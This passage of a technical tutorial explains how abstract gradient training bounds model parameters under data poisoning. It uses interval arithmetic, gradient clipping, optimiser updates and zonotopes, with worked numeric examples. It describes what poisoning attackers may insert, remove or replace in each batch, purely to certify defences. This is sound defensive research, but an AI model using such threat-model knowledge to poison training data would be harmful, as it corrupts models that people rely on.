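where the upper end is 1 if N_L = 0. Multiplying this interval by the interval for g_j bounds the clipped entry, and we can then intersect the result with [−κ, κ].

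For the clean sample A, the gradient length lies in [0.670, 1.604] and the clipping factor in [0.312, 0.747]. The product for w1 is [−0.573, −0.085]. Its lower end combines the largest gradient with the largest factor, although a long gradient always gets a small factor. This is dependency loss again, because g_j also appears inside the norm.

One can reduce the loss by treating the clipped entry as a single function of g_j and the length R of all the other entries:

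g_j · min(1, κ/√(g_j² + R²))

This function never decreases as g_j rises, and its absolute value never increases as R rises. The lower end therefore uses the smallest g_j, with the smallest R if that g_j is negative and the largest R if it is positive. The upper end uses the largest g_j, with the smallest R if that g_j is positive and the largest R if it is negative. Leaving the entry's own term out of the two sums above gives the range of R², so the method still takes little computation.

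| Bound on the clean A after norm clipping, κ = 0.5 | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for the scaling factor | [−0.5, −0.0848] | [−0.5, −0.1908] |
| One function per entry | [−0.3910, −0.0948] | [−0.4909, −0.3116] |
| Exact range | [−0.2774, −0.1709] | [−0.4699, −0.4160] |

The exact range is narrow because A's gradient is always longer than 0.5, so clipping shortens it to 0.5 and only its direction can vary. The interval methods start with a box of gradients that allows many more directions than the network can produce.

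A box also cannot represent the limit on the gradient's length. The first row of the table allows both entries to equal −0.5, which would give the gradient a length of 0.707. For d parameters, a box with every entry in [−κ, κ] has corners at distance κ·√d from the origin. This matters most for replacement. At fixed weights, replacing n samples under norm clipping can move the averaged gradient a Euclidean distance of at most 2nκ/b. The bound for elementwise clipping allows every entry to move by 2nκ/b at once, for a total distance of 2nκ·√d/b. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 times as far. A box would have the same corners under norm clipping, since any single entry can still reach κ. To benefit from norm clipping, the enclosure would have to bound Euclidean distance as well as the range of each entry, as a ball does.

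Norm clipping is also less convenient to compute than elementwise clipping. The norm depends on the gradients of all layers, so the software has to finish the backward pass before it can clip anything. With elementwise clipping, it can clip each gradient entry as soon as the backward pass has bounded it.

### Guarantees per batch and per dataset

All three rules allow n changes in every batch. But if the attacker can choose where to put the changes, the guarantee covers only n changes across the whole dataset, because n + 1 poisoned samples might all be in the same batch.

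The two counts can differ greatly. Sosnin and colleagues usually made one pass over the household electricity data in batches of 10,000, or roughly 200 batches. With n = 100, the bounds allow for about 20,000 poisoned samples if they are spread evenly across the batches. The guarantee against arbitrary placement covers 100 samples, or 0.005% of the data. When n equals the batch size, every sample in the dataset may be poisoned, so the distinction no longer matters.

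Training for several epochs (passes through the data) makes the bound even looser. A poisoned sample has the same altered values in every epoch, but the rules let the attacker choose new samples and new alterations each time. This happens even when the whole dataset forms one batch and the per-batch and per-dataset limits are therefore equal.

If the attacker doesn't know the order of the data, a probabilistic guarantee can cover more poisoned samples than a deterministic one. Sosnin and colleagues suggest assuming that poisoned samples spread randomly across batches and bounding the chance that any batch receives more than the n poisoned samples the bound allows. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 samples are poisoned and training makes one pass in batches of 1,000. Each batch receives 10 poisoned samples on average. The chance that a given batch receives more than 25 is below 0.00002, so the chance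 that any of the 100 batches does is below 0.2%. A bound computed with n = 25 covers this attack with a probability above 99.8%, although its deterministic guarantee covers only 25 poisoned samples in total.

Partition ensembles give a guarantee per dataset. As Ooi explains, they split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. Every training sample reaches only one model, so inserting or deleting a sample changes at most one vote. If the winning class leads by 21 votes, 10 arbitrary insertions or deletions can't change the result. This holds however each model divides its own data into batches. The method certifies only the ensemble, not a single model trained on all the data.

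### What a larger batch can and cannot do

For a fixed n, a larger batch dilutes the attack because the extra contributions in bounded poisoning and the term nκ in replacement are both divided by b. Sosnin and colleagues found that larger batches gave tighter bounds on the prediction error for the household data, using n = 100, ε = 0.01 and batch sizes from 100 to 10,000. At a batch size of 100, the attacker could alter every sample in the batch.

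Dilution applies only to poisoning in the current batch. If the batch in the running example held 100 copies of A and 100 of B, with one of the 200 samples poisoned, the interval for w1 would be [−0.4141, −0.1548], compared with [−0.4135, −0.1553] with none poisoned. The poisoned sample adds only 0.001 to the width. The other 0.258 comes from the uncertain weights, which affect all 200 gradients. A larger batch reduces that part only indirectly, by keeping the parameter box narrower in earlier steps and by needing fewer steps per epoch.

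Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. This restricts how one can train, but it also makes the per-batch guarantee easier to interpret, because fewer batches leave a smaller gap between n per batch and n per dataset.

### Choosing the clipping level

A smaller κ limits the influence of injected samples, but it also slows learning and can change what the model learns. For w2 in the running example, with one replaced sample, the effect is:

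| κ | Averaged gradient on clean data at the midpoint | Replacement interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54875 | [−1, 0.4565] | 1.456 |
| 0.5 | −0.29875 | [−0.5, 0.2065] | 0.706 |
| 0.1 | −0.09875 | [−0.1, 0.0065] | 0.106 |

Lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 makes the interval almost 14 times narrower and the clean step about 5.6 times shorter. The interval is therefore narrower relative to the step, but training needs more steps, and each one starts from uncertain weights.

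Clipping can also change the value at which training settles. Suppose a model has to predict one constant c for three samples with labels 0, 0 and 10. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 3.33. Clipping with κ = 0.5 limits the third sample's gradient to 0.5 in size, so the other two gradients balance it at c = 0.125. If the label 10 is an attack, the clipped result is much better, but if it is a genuine rare case, it has almost no effect on the model.

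Both AGT papers state that increasing κ in the retinal-scan experiment raises the certified accuracy and lowers the nominal accuracy. The replacement formula suggests the opposite trade-off. For a fixed parameter box, the injected samples alone contribute 2nκ/b to the width of each interval, and raising κ never narrows the contribution of the remaining samples. A higher κ could still help over a whole training run if it led to a model with more confident predictions, but such a model would not normally be less accurate on clean data. The papers do not explain the result, and the simplest explanation is that "increasing" should read "decreasing".

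A suitable κ depends on the size of the gradients, which varies between tasks. Sosnin and colleagues used values from 0.02 for film reviews to 0.9 for retinal scans. For a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points, they used a single batch, κ = 0.06 and a learning rate of 1. With these settings, replacing one sample can change a parameter by at most 2 · 0.06/3,000 = 0.00004 in the first step, when the weights are still known exactly.

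## Updating the parameter intervals and measuring how they widen

The last stage of the training step subtracts α times the averaged gradient from the old parameters. If a parameter θ lies in [θ_L, θ_U] and its averaged gradient Δ lies in [Δ_L, Δ_U], interval subtraction puts the new value in

[θ_L − α·Δ_U, θ_U − α·Δ_L]

In the running example, bounded poisoning gives averaged gradients in [−0.4756, −0.1060] for w1 and [−0.8720, −0.2655] for w2. With α = 0.1, the new box is

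w1: [0.9 + 0.0106, 1.1 + 0.0476] = [0.9106, 1.1476]

w2: [0.4 + 0.0265, 0.6 + 0.0872] = [0.4265, 0.6872]

Both intervals have moved up, as the weights do in training on clean data, but they have also become wider.

### Why the new box is sound

Sosnin and colleagues prove soundness by induction over the training steps. Every permitted run starts from the same weights, so the first box is a single point that contains them all. Now suppose the box contains the weights of every permitted run after some number of steps, and pick any one of these runs. Its weights θ lie in the box and its next batch is a permitted version of the original batch. The gradient bounds hold for all such weights and batches, so the run's averaged gradient Δ lies between Δ_L and Δ_U. Since α is positive,

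θ_L − α·Δ_U ≤ θ − α·Δ ≤ θ_U − α·Δ_L

and the run's new weights lie in the new box. The same argument works for every run and every later step.

The proof works with any sound gradient bounds, so the method for computing them can change from step to step. But a single unsound step invalidates the guarantee for the rest of training. The learning rate at each step must also be the same in every run, which a schedule set in advance ensures. Lowering the rate when the validation loss stops improving does not meet this condition, because poisoned data can change when that happens.

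The proof also assumes a fixed order of the data. To avoid this assumption, Sosnin and colleagues suggest taking the smallest and largest gradients over the whole dataset instead of one batch. The bound then covers any batch, but a single sample with an extreme gradient widens the box at every step.

### The width identity

Subtracting the lower end of the new interval from the upper end gives

new width = old width + α · (Δ_U − Δ_L)

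Lorenz and colleagues state the same identity for the radius, which is half the width. The width of the gradient interval is never negative, so the plain interval update never narrows a box. The width stays the same only if the averaged gradient has a single possible value. This can happen in a linear model with hinge loss, where a clean sample's gradient is −y·x for all weights in the box as long as y·ŷ stays below 1.

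Each parameter's interval has zero width when training starts, and each step widens it by the learning rate times the width of the gradient interval. The table shows the result of applying the update to the averaged gradients from each threat model. The last row gives the exact range of each new weight under bounded poisoning, found by minimising and maximising that weight over all starting weights and permitted inputs.

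| Threat (n = 1) | New w1 | Width | New w2 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning in this batch | [0.9155, 1.1413] | 0.226 | [0.4350, 0.6758] | 0.241 |
| Bounded poisoning | [0.9106, 1.1476] | 0.237 | [0.4265, 0.6872] | 0.261 |
| Removal | [0.9039, 1.1768] | 0.273 | [0.4087, 0.7408] | 0.332 |
| Replacement, κ = 0.5 | [0.8769, 1.1500] | 0.273 | [0.3794, 0.6500] | 0.271 |
| Bounded poisoning, exact range | [0.9256, 1.1294] | 0.204 | [0.4576, 0.6539] | 0.196 |

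About two thirds of the widening under bounded poisoning occurs even with a clean batch. The exact ranges are almost as wide as the old intervals, and the range for w2 is slightly narrower, so nearly all the widening is overestimation.

Some of that overestimation comes from the gradient intervals, and some from the final subtraction. For fixed hidden values h_A and h_B, the step turns w2 into

(1 − 0.1·(h_A² + h_B²)) · w2 + 0.1·(h_A + h_B)

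When h_A is near 1, the factor multiplying w2 is about 0.9, so the step brings different starting values closer together. A larger w2 has a larger gradient, so the step subtracts more from it. Interval subtraction misses this effect because it treats the old weight and its gradient as independent. Affine forms keep the dependence between them, so they can narrow the set.

### Repeating the step

A single weight θ with loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ, shows how the intervals widen. Each step multiplies the true distance between two runs by 1 − α, but the interval update multiplies the width of the box by 1 + α. Starting from [−1, 1] with α = 0.1, every run is within [−0.35, 0.35] after ten steps, while the computed box is [−2.59, 2.59]. After 50 steps, the runs are within about 0.005 of zero and the box extends past ±117.

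In the running example, a second step on the same batch gives w1 in [0.9162, 1.2001] and w2 in [0.4418, 0.7749]. The widths increase by 0.047 and 0.072, compared with 0.037 and 0.061 in the first step. A wider box gives wider gradient intervals, which widen the next box even more. If the gradient interval stays at least c times as wide as the box, the width grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1 + α·c per step.

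Elementwise clipping ensures that the parameter intervals widen at most linearly with the number of steps. Each clipped gradient interval is at most 2κ wide, so each step adds at most 2ακ to the width of a parameter interval.

### Convergence and divergence

Lorenz and colleagues examine when training with intervals can still converge. They assume full-batch gradient descent with a decreasing learning rate, bounded gradients, and a convex loss with one optimum and no other point where the gradient is zero. ReLU networks generally violate the assumption about the loss, because they have flat regions and many equally good sets of weights. The argument, which Lorenz and colleagues call a proof sketch, is therefore a guide to the method's behaviour and not a guarantee for neural networks.

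They distinguish two causes of divergence. One is that the attacker may be able to create a dataset on which gradient descent itself fails. Suppose a model ŷ = θ·x trains on one sample with y = 1, squared error and a learning rate of 0.9. Each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − 1.8x². For x = 1 this factor is −0.8, so training converges, but for x = 1.1 it is about −1.18, so training diverges. If the attacker can change x by up to ε = 0.1, any sound bound must therefore diverge too, even an exact one.

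The other cause of a diverging box is overestimation. With the loss θ²/2, for example, every run converges to zero while the box grows without limit. To tell which cause is responsible, one would have to find an attack that makes training diverge, or a tighter method whose bounds remain finite. In experiments with ε = 0.1, Lorenz and colleagues found that some random initialisations failed to converge. They suggest that one of these two effects is the likely reason, but don't determine which.

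To study overestimation, they extend a standard proof that tracks the squared distance from the weights θ to the optimum θ*. A step reduces this distance if the product of (θ − θ*) and the gradient is positive and the learning rate is small enough. They claim that the interval version of this product is positive exactly when the parameter box and the set of optima do not overlap. By this claim, training starts to diverge as soon as the box contains the optimum.

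The claim is correct for one weight and an exact gradient interval. Once the box contains the optimum, the gradient interval contains both signs, so the lower end of the box moves down and the upper end moves up. With two weights, the interval for one of them can diverge before the box contains the optimum. For example, if the loss is (θ1² + θ2²)/2, with θ1 in [1, 2] and θ2 in [−1, 1], the optimum (0, 0) is outside the box, but both ends of the interval for θ2 already move outwards.

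Loose gradient bounds can also stop progress early, even when the box contains no optimum. In the third step of the running example, the upper end of the averaged gradient for w1 rises to 0.008, so the lower end of the box falls from 0.9162 to 0.9154. Every permitted run still increases w1 at this point, and no weights in the box minimise the loss for any permitted version of the batch. Minimising it would require w1·w2 to be at least 0.948, but the largest product in the box is 0.930.

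A decreasing learning rate does not solve the problem either. Convergence proofs for gradient descent usually require the learning rates to add up to infinity, so that training can reach the optimum from any starting point. But by the width identity, each update widens the box by the learning rate times the width of the gradient interval. If the gradient width stays above some positive value, learning rates that add up to infinity make the box grow without bound.

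### Small steps or few steps

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training should take few steps and that each step should be small. These goals conflict, because training with smaller steps usually takes more of them. The loss θ²/2 allows a direct test, in which the box starts at [0.99, 1.01] and training continues until the box contains the optimum at zero.

| Learning rate | Steps until the box contains the optimum | Largest distance from the optimum in the box |
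|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.178 |
| 0.01 | 231 | 0.198 |

With small steps, the box takes longer to contain the optimum, but training also takes longer and the final bound is slightly worse. In this example at least, taking fewer steps matters more than taking smaller ones.

Lorenz and colleagues also varied the learning rate for small networks trained on two half-moons with ε = 0.01. They could certify 71% of test points at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% at 1, 74% at 5 and 72% at 10. They attribute the increase to faster training, which leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate. However, a separate experiment at the same ε had a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points across ten random seeds, so these differences are too small to support either recommendation.

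Their pretraining experiments give better evidence for taking few steps. They first trained models on 100 unaltered samples to different levels of accuracy, then continued with interval training. The closer a model was to its final accuracy when interval training began, the more predictions they could certify at the end.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds λ·θ to the gradient, which pulls every weight towards zero. The update is

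θ_new = θ − α·(Δ + λ·θ) = (1 − α·λ)·θ − α·Δ

The two forms are equal for numbers but not for intervals. In the first, θ appears twice, so interval arithmetic adds α·λ times the old width. The second merges the two appearances before taking intervals. For α·λ between 0 and 1, it gives

new width = (1 − α·λ) · old width + α · (Δ_U − Δ_L)

The box narrows if λ is larger than the width of the gradient interval divided by the width of the box. In the running example, λ must exceed 1.85 for w1 and 3.03 for w2.

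| λ | Widths of w1 and w2, merged | Widths of w1 and w2, not merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237, 0.261 | 0.237, 0.261 |
| 0.01 | 0.2368, 0.2605 | 0.2372, 0.2609 |
| 4 | 0.157, 0.181 | 0.317, 0.341 |

Such strong decay would ruin the model. With λ = 4, a single clean step from the midpoint of the box takes w1 from 1 to about 0.63. Practical values of λ are usually 0.1 or less, and at those values the merged form has little effect on a single step. It can still help over a long run, because if the gradient interval has constant width G, the width of the box approaches G/λ instead of growing forever.

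When training also clips gradients, one can merge the decay term with the old weight only if training adds that term after clipping. If the decay term is part of each clipped gradient, it no longer multiplies θ by a fixed factor.

### Momentum

Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT also applies to training with momentum and to adaptive methods such as Adam, but to keep the explanation simple they write out the algorithm and its proof only for SGD. Momentum needs just one more interval per parameter. Training keeps a velocity v, which is a running sum of past gradients, and updates it with a factor μ between 0 and 1:

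v_new = μ·v + Δ

θ_new = θ − α·v_new

The interval version is

v_new lies in [μ·v_L + Δ_L, μ·v_U + Δ_U]

θ_new lies in [θ_L − α·v_new,U, θ_U − α·v_new,L]

where v_new,L and v_new,U are the ends of the new velocity interval. The soundness proof works as before if the induction covers both θ and v. The widths follow

new width of v = μ · old width of v + (Δ_U − Δ_L)

new width of θ = old width of θ + α · new width of v

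If the velocity in the running example starts at zero, the first step is the same as without momentum. With μ = 0.9, the second step gives widths of 0.317 for w1 and 0.388 for w2, compared with 0.284 and 0.333 without momentum. If the gradient width stays constant, each step eventually widens the box 1/(1 − μ) times as much as a plain SGD step, or ten times as much for μ = 0.9. A constant gradient also eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step, so the extra widening is less of a disadvantage than it looks.

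Once the gradient intervals are known, the momentum update causes no further overestimation. Each past gradient affects several later steps, but it always enters with the same sign, so each bound on θ uses the same end of that gradient's interval every time, and there is no dependency loss.

### Adam

Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares:

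m_new = β1·m + (1 − β1)·Δ

s_new = β2·s + (1 − β2)·Δ²

θ_new = θ − α · m̂ / (√ŝ + c)

Here m̂ and ŝ are m_new and s_new corrected for starting at zero, and c is a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸. Bounding this update requires interval squares, square roots and division. Square roots are easy to bound because the function is increasing. Division is simple if the divisor's interval excludes zero, and Lorenz and colleagues give the rule for that case. Sosnin and colleagues leave interval division out of their longer account of AGT because divisor intervals containing zero cause difficulties and their analysis does not need division.

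The constant c keeps the divisor positive, so the interval quotient is always finite, but it can be too wide to be useful. In the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √ŝ equals its absolute value. Ignoring c, the true quotient for w1 in the running example is exactly −1, since every possible gradient is negative. But dividing the interval for m̂, [−0.4756, −0.1060], by the interval for √ŝ, [0.1060, 0.4756], gives [−4.49, −0.22]. If the gradient interval contains zero, as it does under replacement, √ŝ can also be zero, and the interval quotient can reach tens of millions even though the true quotient in the first step always lies in [−1, 1].

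One can limit the damage with a bound that treats m̂ and √ŝ together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of m̂/√ŝ is at most

(1 − β1) / √((1 − β2)·(1 − β1²/β2))

for the usual settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, which is about 7.27. No Adam step with these settings can move a weight by more than 7.27α, whatever the data. Intersecting the interval quotient with [−7.27, 7.27] therefore keeps the bound sound and limits the widening to 14.54α per step. This limit holds even under replacement poisoning without clipping, although a box that reached it at every step would soon be too wide to certify anything.

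### Training settings on the household electricity data

Sosnin and colleagues used the household electricity data to test how learning rate, batch size, and network width and depth affect the bounds on test-set mean squared error during training. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They trained it for one pass through the data in batches of 10,000, with an initial learning rate of 0.02. The attacker could change the features of 100 samples per batch by up to 0.01 but could not change labels.

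The worst-case error is found by bounding the output for each test sample over the parameter box and taking the point farthest from the label. This error depends on both the width of the box and how the output bounds respond to uncertain weights, but the width identity explains only the width of the box.

A higher learning rate α made the model train faster and the bounds loosen faster. In the first step, the weights are known exactly, so the gradient interval doesn't depend on α, and both the distance the weights move and the width of the new parameter intervals are proportional to α. Comparing learning rates after the same number of steps therefore doesn't show which one gives the best bound for an equally well-trained model.

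The learning rate also fell during training, following α/(1 + 0.2t). If t counts batches, the rates over 205 batches add up to about 0.38, compared with 4.1 for a constant rate. The final width of a parameter's interval is at most this sum times the width of its widest gradient interval, so the schedule greatly limits how far the box can widen. With clipping at κ = 0.05, no interval could become wider than 0.038.

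Larger batches tightened the bounds because they diluted the attack and so narrowed the gradient interval. Lorenz and colleagues found almost no effect on the half-moons dataset, where they certified 72.5% of test points with batches of 50 or 100 and 70.5% with batches of 500 or 1,000. The two results are compatible because they let the attacker alter every sample, so the number of poisoned samples grows in proportion to the batch size and a larger batch does not dilute the attack.

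Wider networks had looser bounds. Each hidden unit adds an uncertain term to the output, which widens the bounds on the loss derivative. That derivative is a factor in the gradient of every weight, so all the parameter intervals widen more at the next update. On the half-moons dataset, the share of certified points rose from 71.5% with 10 units per layer to 79% with 30, then fell to 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to overestimation, which increases with the size of the network. Given the variation between seeds, this pattern is weak evidence.

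Deeper networks also had looser bounds, since each additional layer multiplies the signal by another uncertain weight. If every weight may differ from 1 by 10%, the product of two weights lies in [0.81, 1.21] and the product of four lies in [0.656, 1.464], which is about twice as wide. The backward pass multiplies by uncertain weights again, so both passes widen the gradients, and the update adds this extra width to the parameter intervals.

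Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker likewise found that their bounds became looser with greater depth and longer training. When they trained classifiers on the outputs of large language models, smaller clipping values gave tighter bounds. This is expected because each step widens the intervals by at most 2ακ.

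## Affine forms and zonotopes that keep linear dependencies

Affine arithmetic keeps the connection between a weight and its gradient by writing both in terms of the same symbols. An affine form is a centre value plus a weighted sum of symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

u = u0 + u1·e1 + u2·e2 + … + um·em

An affine form u has radius r(u) = |u1| + … + |um|, and its values fill the interval from u0 − r(u) to u0 + r(u). Quantities that share a symbol vary together. A vector of affine forms with shared symbols describes a zonotope, a convex set that is symmetric about its centre. If no two entries share a symbol, the zonotope is a box.

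To add or subtract two forms, we add or subtract their coefficients symbol by symbol. This is exact, so x − x gives 0. Multiplication produces products of symbols, which an affine form can't hold, so a new symbol has to cover them:

u·v = u0·v0 + Σ_i (u0·v_i + v0·u_i)·e_i + r(u)·r(v)·e_new

The last term is large enough because the uncertain parts of u and v are at most r(u) and r(v) in size. When a symbol multiplies itself, we can get a slightly tighter bound by replacing e², which lies in [0, 1], with 1/2 + (1/2)·e_new.

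Affine forms give tighter bounds than intervals on the earlier example x(10 − x). For x in [3, 5], we write x = 4 + e1, and the product rule gives 24 + 2e1 + e2, or [21, 27]. Interval arithmetic gave [15, 35], and the true range is [21, 25]. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the affine result [23.79, 24.21] is 5% wider than the true range, while the interval result is still five times as wide as the true range.

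### One step on sample A

Suppose the batch contains only sample A, without poisoning, so that x = 1 and y = 1. The parameter box becomes w1 = 1 + 0.1e1 and w2 = 0.5 + 0.1e2. The hidden unit is on throughout, so the forward pass and the loss derivative are

ŷ = w1·w2 = 0.5 + 0.05e1 + 0.1e2 + 0.01e3

2(ŷ − 1) = −1 + 0.1e1 + 0.2e2 + 0.02e3

The gradient for w2 is the loss derivative times the hidden value, 1 + 0.1e1. This product contains the term 0.1e1 from the loss derivative and −0.1e1 from the hidden value, and the two cancel. What remains is

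−1 + 0.2e2 + 0.02e3 + 0.01e1² + 0.02e1·e2 + 0.002e1·e3

The rule for squares moves the centre by 0.005, and one new symbol can cover the rest of the quadratic terms:

gradient for w2 = −0.995 + 0.2e2 + 0.02e3 + 0.027e4

The update subtracts a tenth of this from w2, which is exact because it involves only sums:

new w2 = 0.5995 + 0.08e2 − 0.002e3 − 0.0027e4

The same steps for the other weight give new w1 = 1.049 + 0.095e1 − 0.001e3 − 0.0022e5. The table compares the resulting ranges.

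| Quantity | Intervals | Affine forms | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ŷ | [0.36, 0.66] | [0.34, 0.66] | [0.36, 0.66] |
| Loss derivative | [−1.28, −0.68] | [−1.32, −0.68] | [−1.28, −0.68] |
| Gradient for w1 | [−0.768, −0.272] | [−0.572, −0.408] | [−0.556, −0.408] |
| Gradient for w2 | [−1.408, −0.612] | [−1.242, −0.748] | [−1.232, −0.748] |
| New w1 | [0.9272, 1.1768] | [0.9508, 1.1472] | [0.9512, 1.1455] |
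| New w2 | [0.4612, 0.7408] | [0.5148, 0.6842] | [0.5152, 0.6828] |

The range of w2 had width 0.2 before the step. Interval arithmetic widens it to 0.280, while the affine form narrows it to 0.169, close to the exact 0.168. The gap grows if training continues. After a second step on A, interval arithmetic gives w2 the range [0.4850, 0.8755], and the affine form gives [0.6015, 0.7532].

### Why the set can narrow

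A step maps the weights w to F(w) = w − α·∇L(w). If two runs differ slightly in w2, the step multiplies the difference by 1 minus α times the second derivative of the loss in w2. For sample A this derivative is 2·w1², which is 2 at the midpoint, so the factor is 1 − 0.1·2 = 0.8 and the coefficient of e2 falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The second derivative in w1 is only 0.5, so the step multiplies the coefficient of e1 by 0.95.

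Runs therefore move closer together where the loss curves upwards and the learning rate is not too high, and they move apart where the loss curves downwards, so every sound enclosure must widen there. The loss on A curves upwards in every direction as long as w1·w2 lies between 1/3 and 1, which holds throughout this box. If w1·w2 is below 1/3, the loss curves downwards in some direction. The e1 term cancels completely in the gradient for w2 only because the mixed second derivative, 4·w1·w2 − 2, is 0 at this midpoint, where w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5.

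For the loss θ²/2 with θ = e1, the gradient is also e1, so a step with α = 0.1 gives exactly 0.9e1. After ten steps the affine range is [−0.35, 0.35], the same as the true range, whereas the interval update had reached [−2.59, 2.59].

The mean-value form uses the same curvature without any symbols. If m is the midpoint of the box and the interval D_j contains the derivative of F with respect to w_j over the whole box, then F(w) lies in

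F(m) + Σ_j D_j · (w_j − m_j)

For the new w2 on sample A, F(m) is 0.6. Its derivative with respect to w2 is 1 − 0.2·w1², which lies in [0.758, 0.838], and its derivative with respect to w1 is 0.2 − 0.4·w1·w2, which lies in [−0.064, 0.056]. This gives 0.6 ± 0.0902, or [0.5098, 0.6902], which is narrower than the old interval but wider than the affine range. It is wider because the mean-value form uses the least favourable derivative anywhere in the box, while the affine form uses the derivative at the midpoint and bounds the remainder separately. The mean-value form needs interval bounds on all second derivatives of the loss, which form a p × p matrix for p weights. It also fails when a ReLU may switch, because the gradient then jumps.

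The absolute error of both methods falls as the box shrinks. If w1 lies in [0.99, 1.01] and w2 in [0.49, 0.51], the affine range of the gradient for w1 is 1.4% wider than the exact range, compared with 11% for the original box. The interval range becomes wider relative to the exact range over the same change, going from 3.4 to 4.8 times its width. The affine remainder is a product of two radii, so making the box ten times narrower makes the remainder a hundred times smaller.

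### Where affine forms are looser

Affine forms give ŷ the range [0.34, 0.66], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.36, 0.66]. The affine range is wider because a new symbol, e3, replaces the product of e1 and e2. At the low corner of the box, e1 and e2 are both −1, so their product is +1, but e3 can still be −1. For independent factors, the affine product has the same range as Rump's midpoint-radius product. It therefore makes sense to intersect the affine and interval ranges before deciding whether a unit is on, as is done with CROWN and IBP.

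Poisoned sample B shows this at a ReLU. Its input is x = 0.05 + 0.1e6, so the input to the hidden unit is

ẑ = 0.05 + 0.005e1 + 0.1e6 + 0.01e7

The range of this form is [−0.065, 0.165], but endpoints give [−0.055, 0.165], which is the range to use. The upper line is the same as in CROWN, with slope 0.75, and the lower line runs parallel to it through zero. The ReLU lies between 0.75·ẑ and 0.75·ẑ + 0.04125, so

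z = 0.75·ẑ + 0.0206 + 0.0206e8

with the constants rounded. The range of this form is about [−0.049, 0.165]. It contains negative numbers, which a ReLU never returns, because a slanted band cannot follow the flat part of the curve.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the range [−1, 1]. It uses a slope of 0.5 and sets both the constant and the new coefficient to 0.5, though 0.25 is enough for both. The result is sound but bounds the network's output by [0, 3], no better than interval arithmetic. Using 0.25 tightens the bound to [0, 2.5], and the exact range is [0, 2].

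The derivative of the ReLU is harder to bound. Because it jumps at zero, any band between parallel lines that contains it must be at least 1 tall. Its affine form therefore needs a new symbol with coefficient at least 0.5. The natural choice is the switch s = 0.5 + 0.5e9, which shares no symbols with ẑ. Multiplying s by the input x of the poisoned B gives the range [−0.1, 0.15], which is wider than the [−0.05, 0.15] from interval arithmetic. The true range is [0, 0.15].

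Carrying affine forms through to the gradient for w1 gives about [−0.184, 0.135] for the poisoned B, which is wider than the interval [−0.18, 0.06]. Treating s·x as the single function ReLU(x), which is correct here because w1 is positive, narrows it only to about [−0.181, 0.072]. B's input varies by twice its central value, so the quadratic remainders are large and there is little linear dependence to preserve. One can then replace the affine form with a new symbol that covers the interval. For example, treating the on and off states separately gave the interval [−0.18, 0], which becomes −0.09 + 0.09e10.

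A straight band fits smooth functions much more closely. If the poisoned A's output, which lies in [0.324, 0.726], is a logit, then σ(ŷ) stays within about 0.0027 of 0.2198·ŷ + 0.5117, so nearly all of the probability's variation remains tied to the weights.

Elementwise clipping is a shifted ReLU. With κ = 0.5, clipping the gradient for w1 on the clean A computes −0.5 + ReLU(g + 0.5), where g + 0.5 lies in [−0.072, 0.092]. The band around this ReLU has slope 0.561 and adds a new symbol with coefficient 0.020. The gradient for w2 lies entirely below −0.5, so clipping turns it into the constant −0.5 and removes all its symbols. When this happens, the update only shifts the weight and no longer narrows its range.

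### More symbols at every step

When a network's weights are known, each layer maps a zonotope exactly, except where a ReLU may be on or off, which requires a new symbol. Athavale and colleagues use this to verify networks with a single layer of 500 ReLUs, or six layers of 50. They follow two nearby inputs through one network and bound the difference between the outputs. Both computations must use the same symbols, or the bound would be no tighter than one found by subtracting two separate output bounds.

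During training the weights are uncertain too, so almost every multiplication adds a symbol. The single step on A added e3, e4 and e5 for a network with only two weights. In a larger network, every weight gradient is a product with its own remainder, so each step adds at least one symbol per weight unless we merge some. A zonotope for 10,000 weights with 10,000 symbols can have 100 million coefficients, while a box needs 20,000 numbers.

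Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, run gradient descent for linear regression on zonotopes and count the terms in the gradient. If the data has p symbols and the weights have q, the gradient can contain on the order of p²·q distinct products of symbols, because it multiplies the weights by the data twice. If each product becomes a new symbol, the number of symbols grows exponentially with the number of steps.

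To merge symbols soundly, choose the ones to remove, add up the absolute values of their coefficients separately for each weight, and give each weight a fresh symbol with that sum as its coefficient. After the step on A, we can merge e3, e4 and e5:

w1 = 1.049 + 0.095e1 + 0.0032f1

w2 = 0.5995 + 0.08e2 + 0.0047f2

The range of each weight stays the same, but the forms no longer record that e3 moved both weights in the same direction. The two remainders need separate fresh symbols, f1 and f2, because a shared symbol would exclude weight vectors in which one remainder is high and the other low, and these may be reachable.

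Merging every symbol after each step turns the zonotope back into a box. Using affine forms within each step and storing only a box between steps narrows the intervals for both weights on sample A, but it can fail when the weights interact. Suppose a quadratic loss in three weights has curvature 1 in each weight and mixed second derivatives of 0.8. With α = 0.1, each step multiplies any difference between two runs by a matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere. All differences shrink, the slowest by 2% per step. But if the three intervals are equally wide, the smallest box around the result is 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.06 times as wide. After 50 steps the box is about 18 times as wide as at the start, even though the computation within each step is exact.

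Rotating the coordinates prevents this growth. If the axes of the box point along the principal directions of the curvature, the step scales each side separately, here by 0.74, 0.98 and 0.98. Merging in rotated coordinates means multiplying the zonotope by an invertible matrix, merging, and multiplying the result by the inverse.

### Any n of b samples

Symbols work well when we know which data are uncertain, because each uncertain value can have its own symbol. They don't fit an attacker who can alter any n of b samples, because if every sample has symbols, the zonotope also includes the results of altering all b samples at once.

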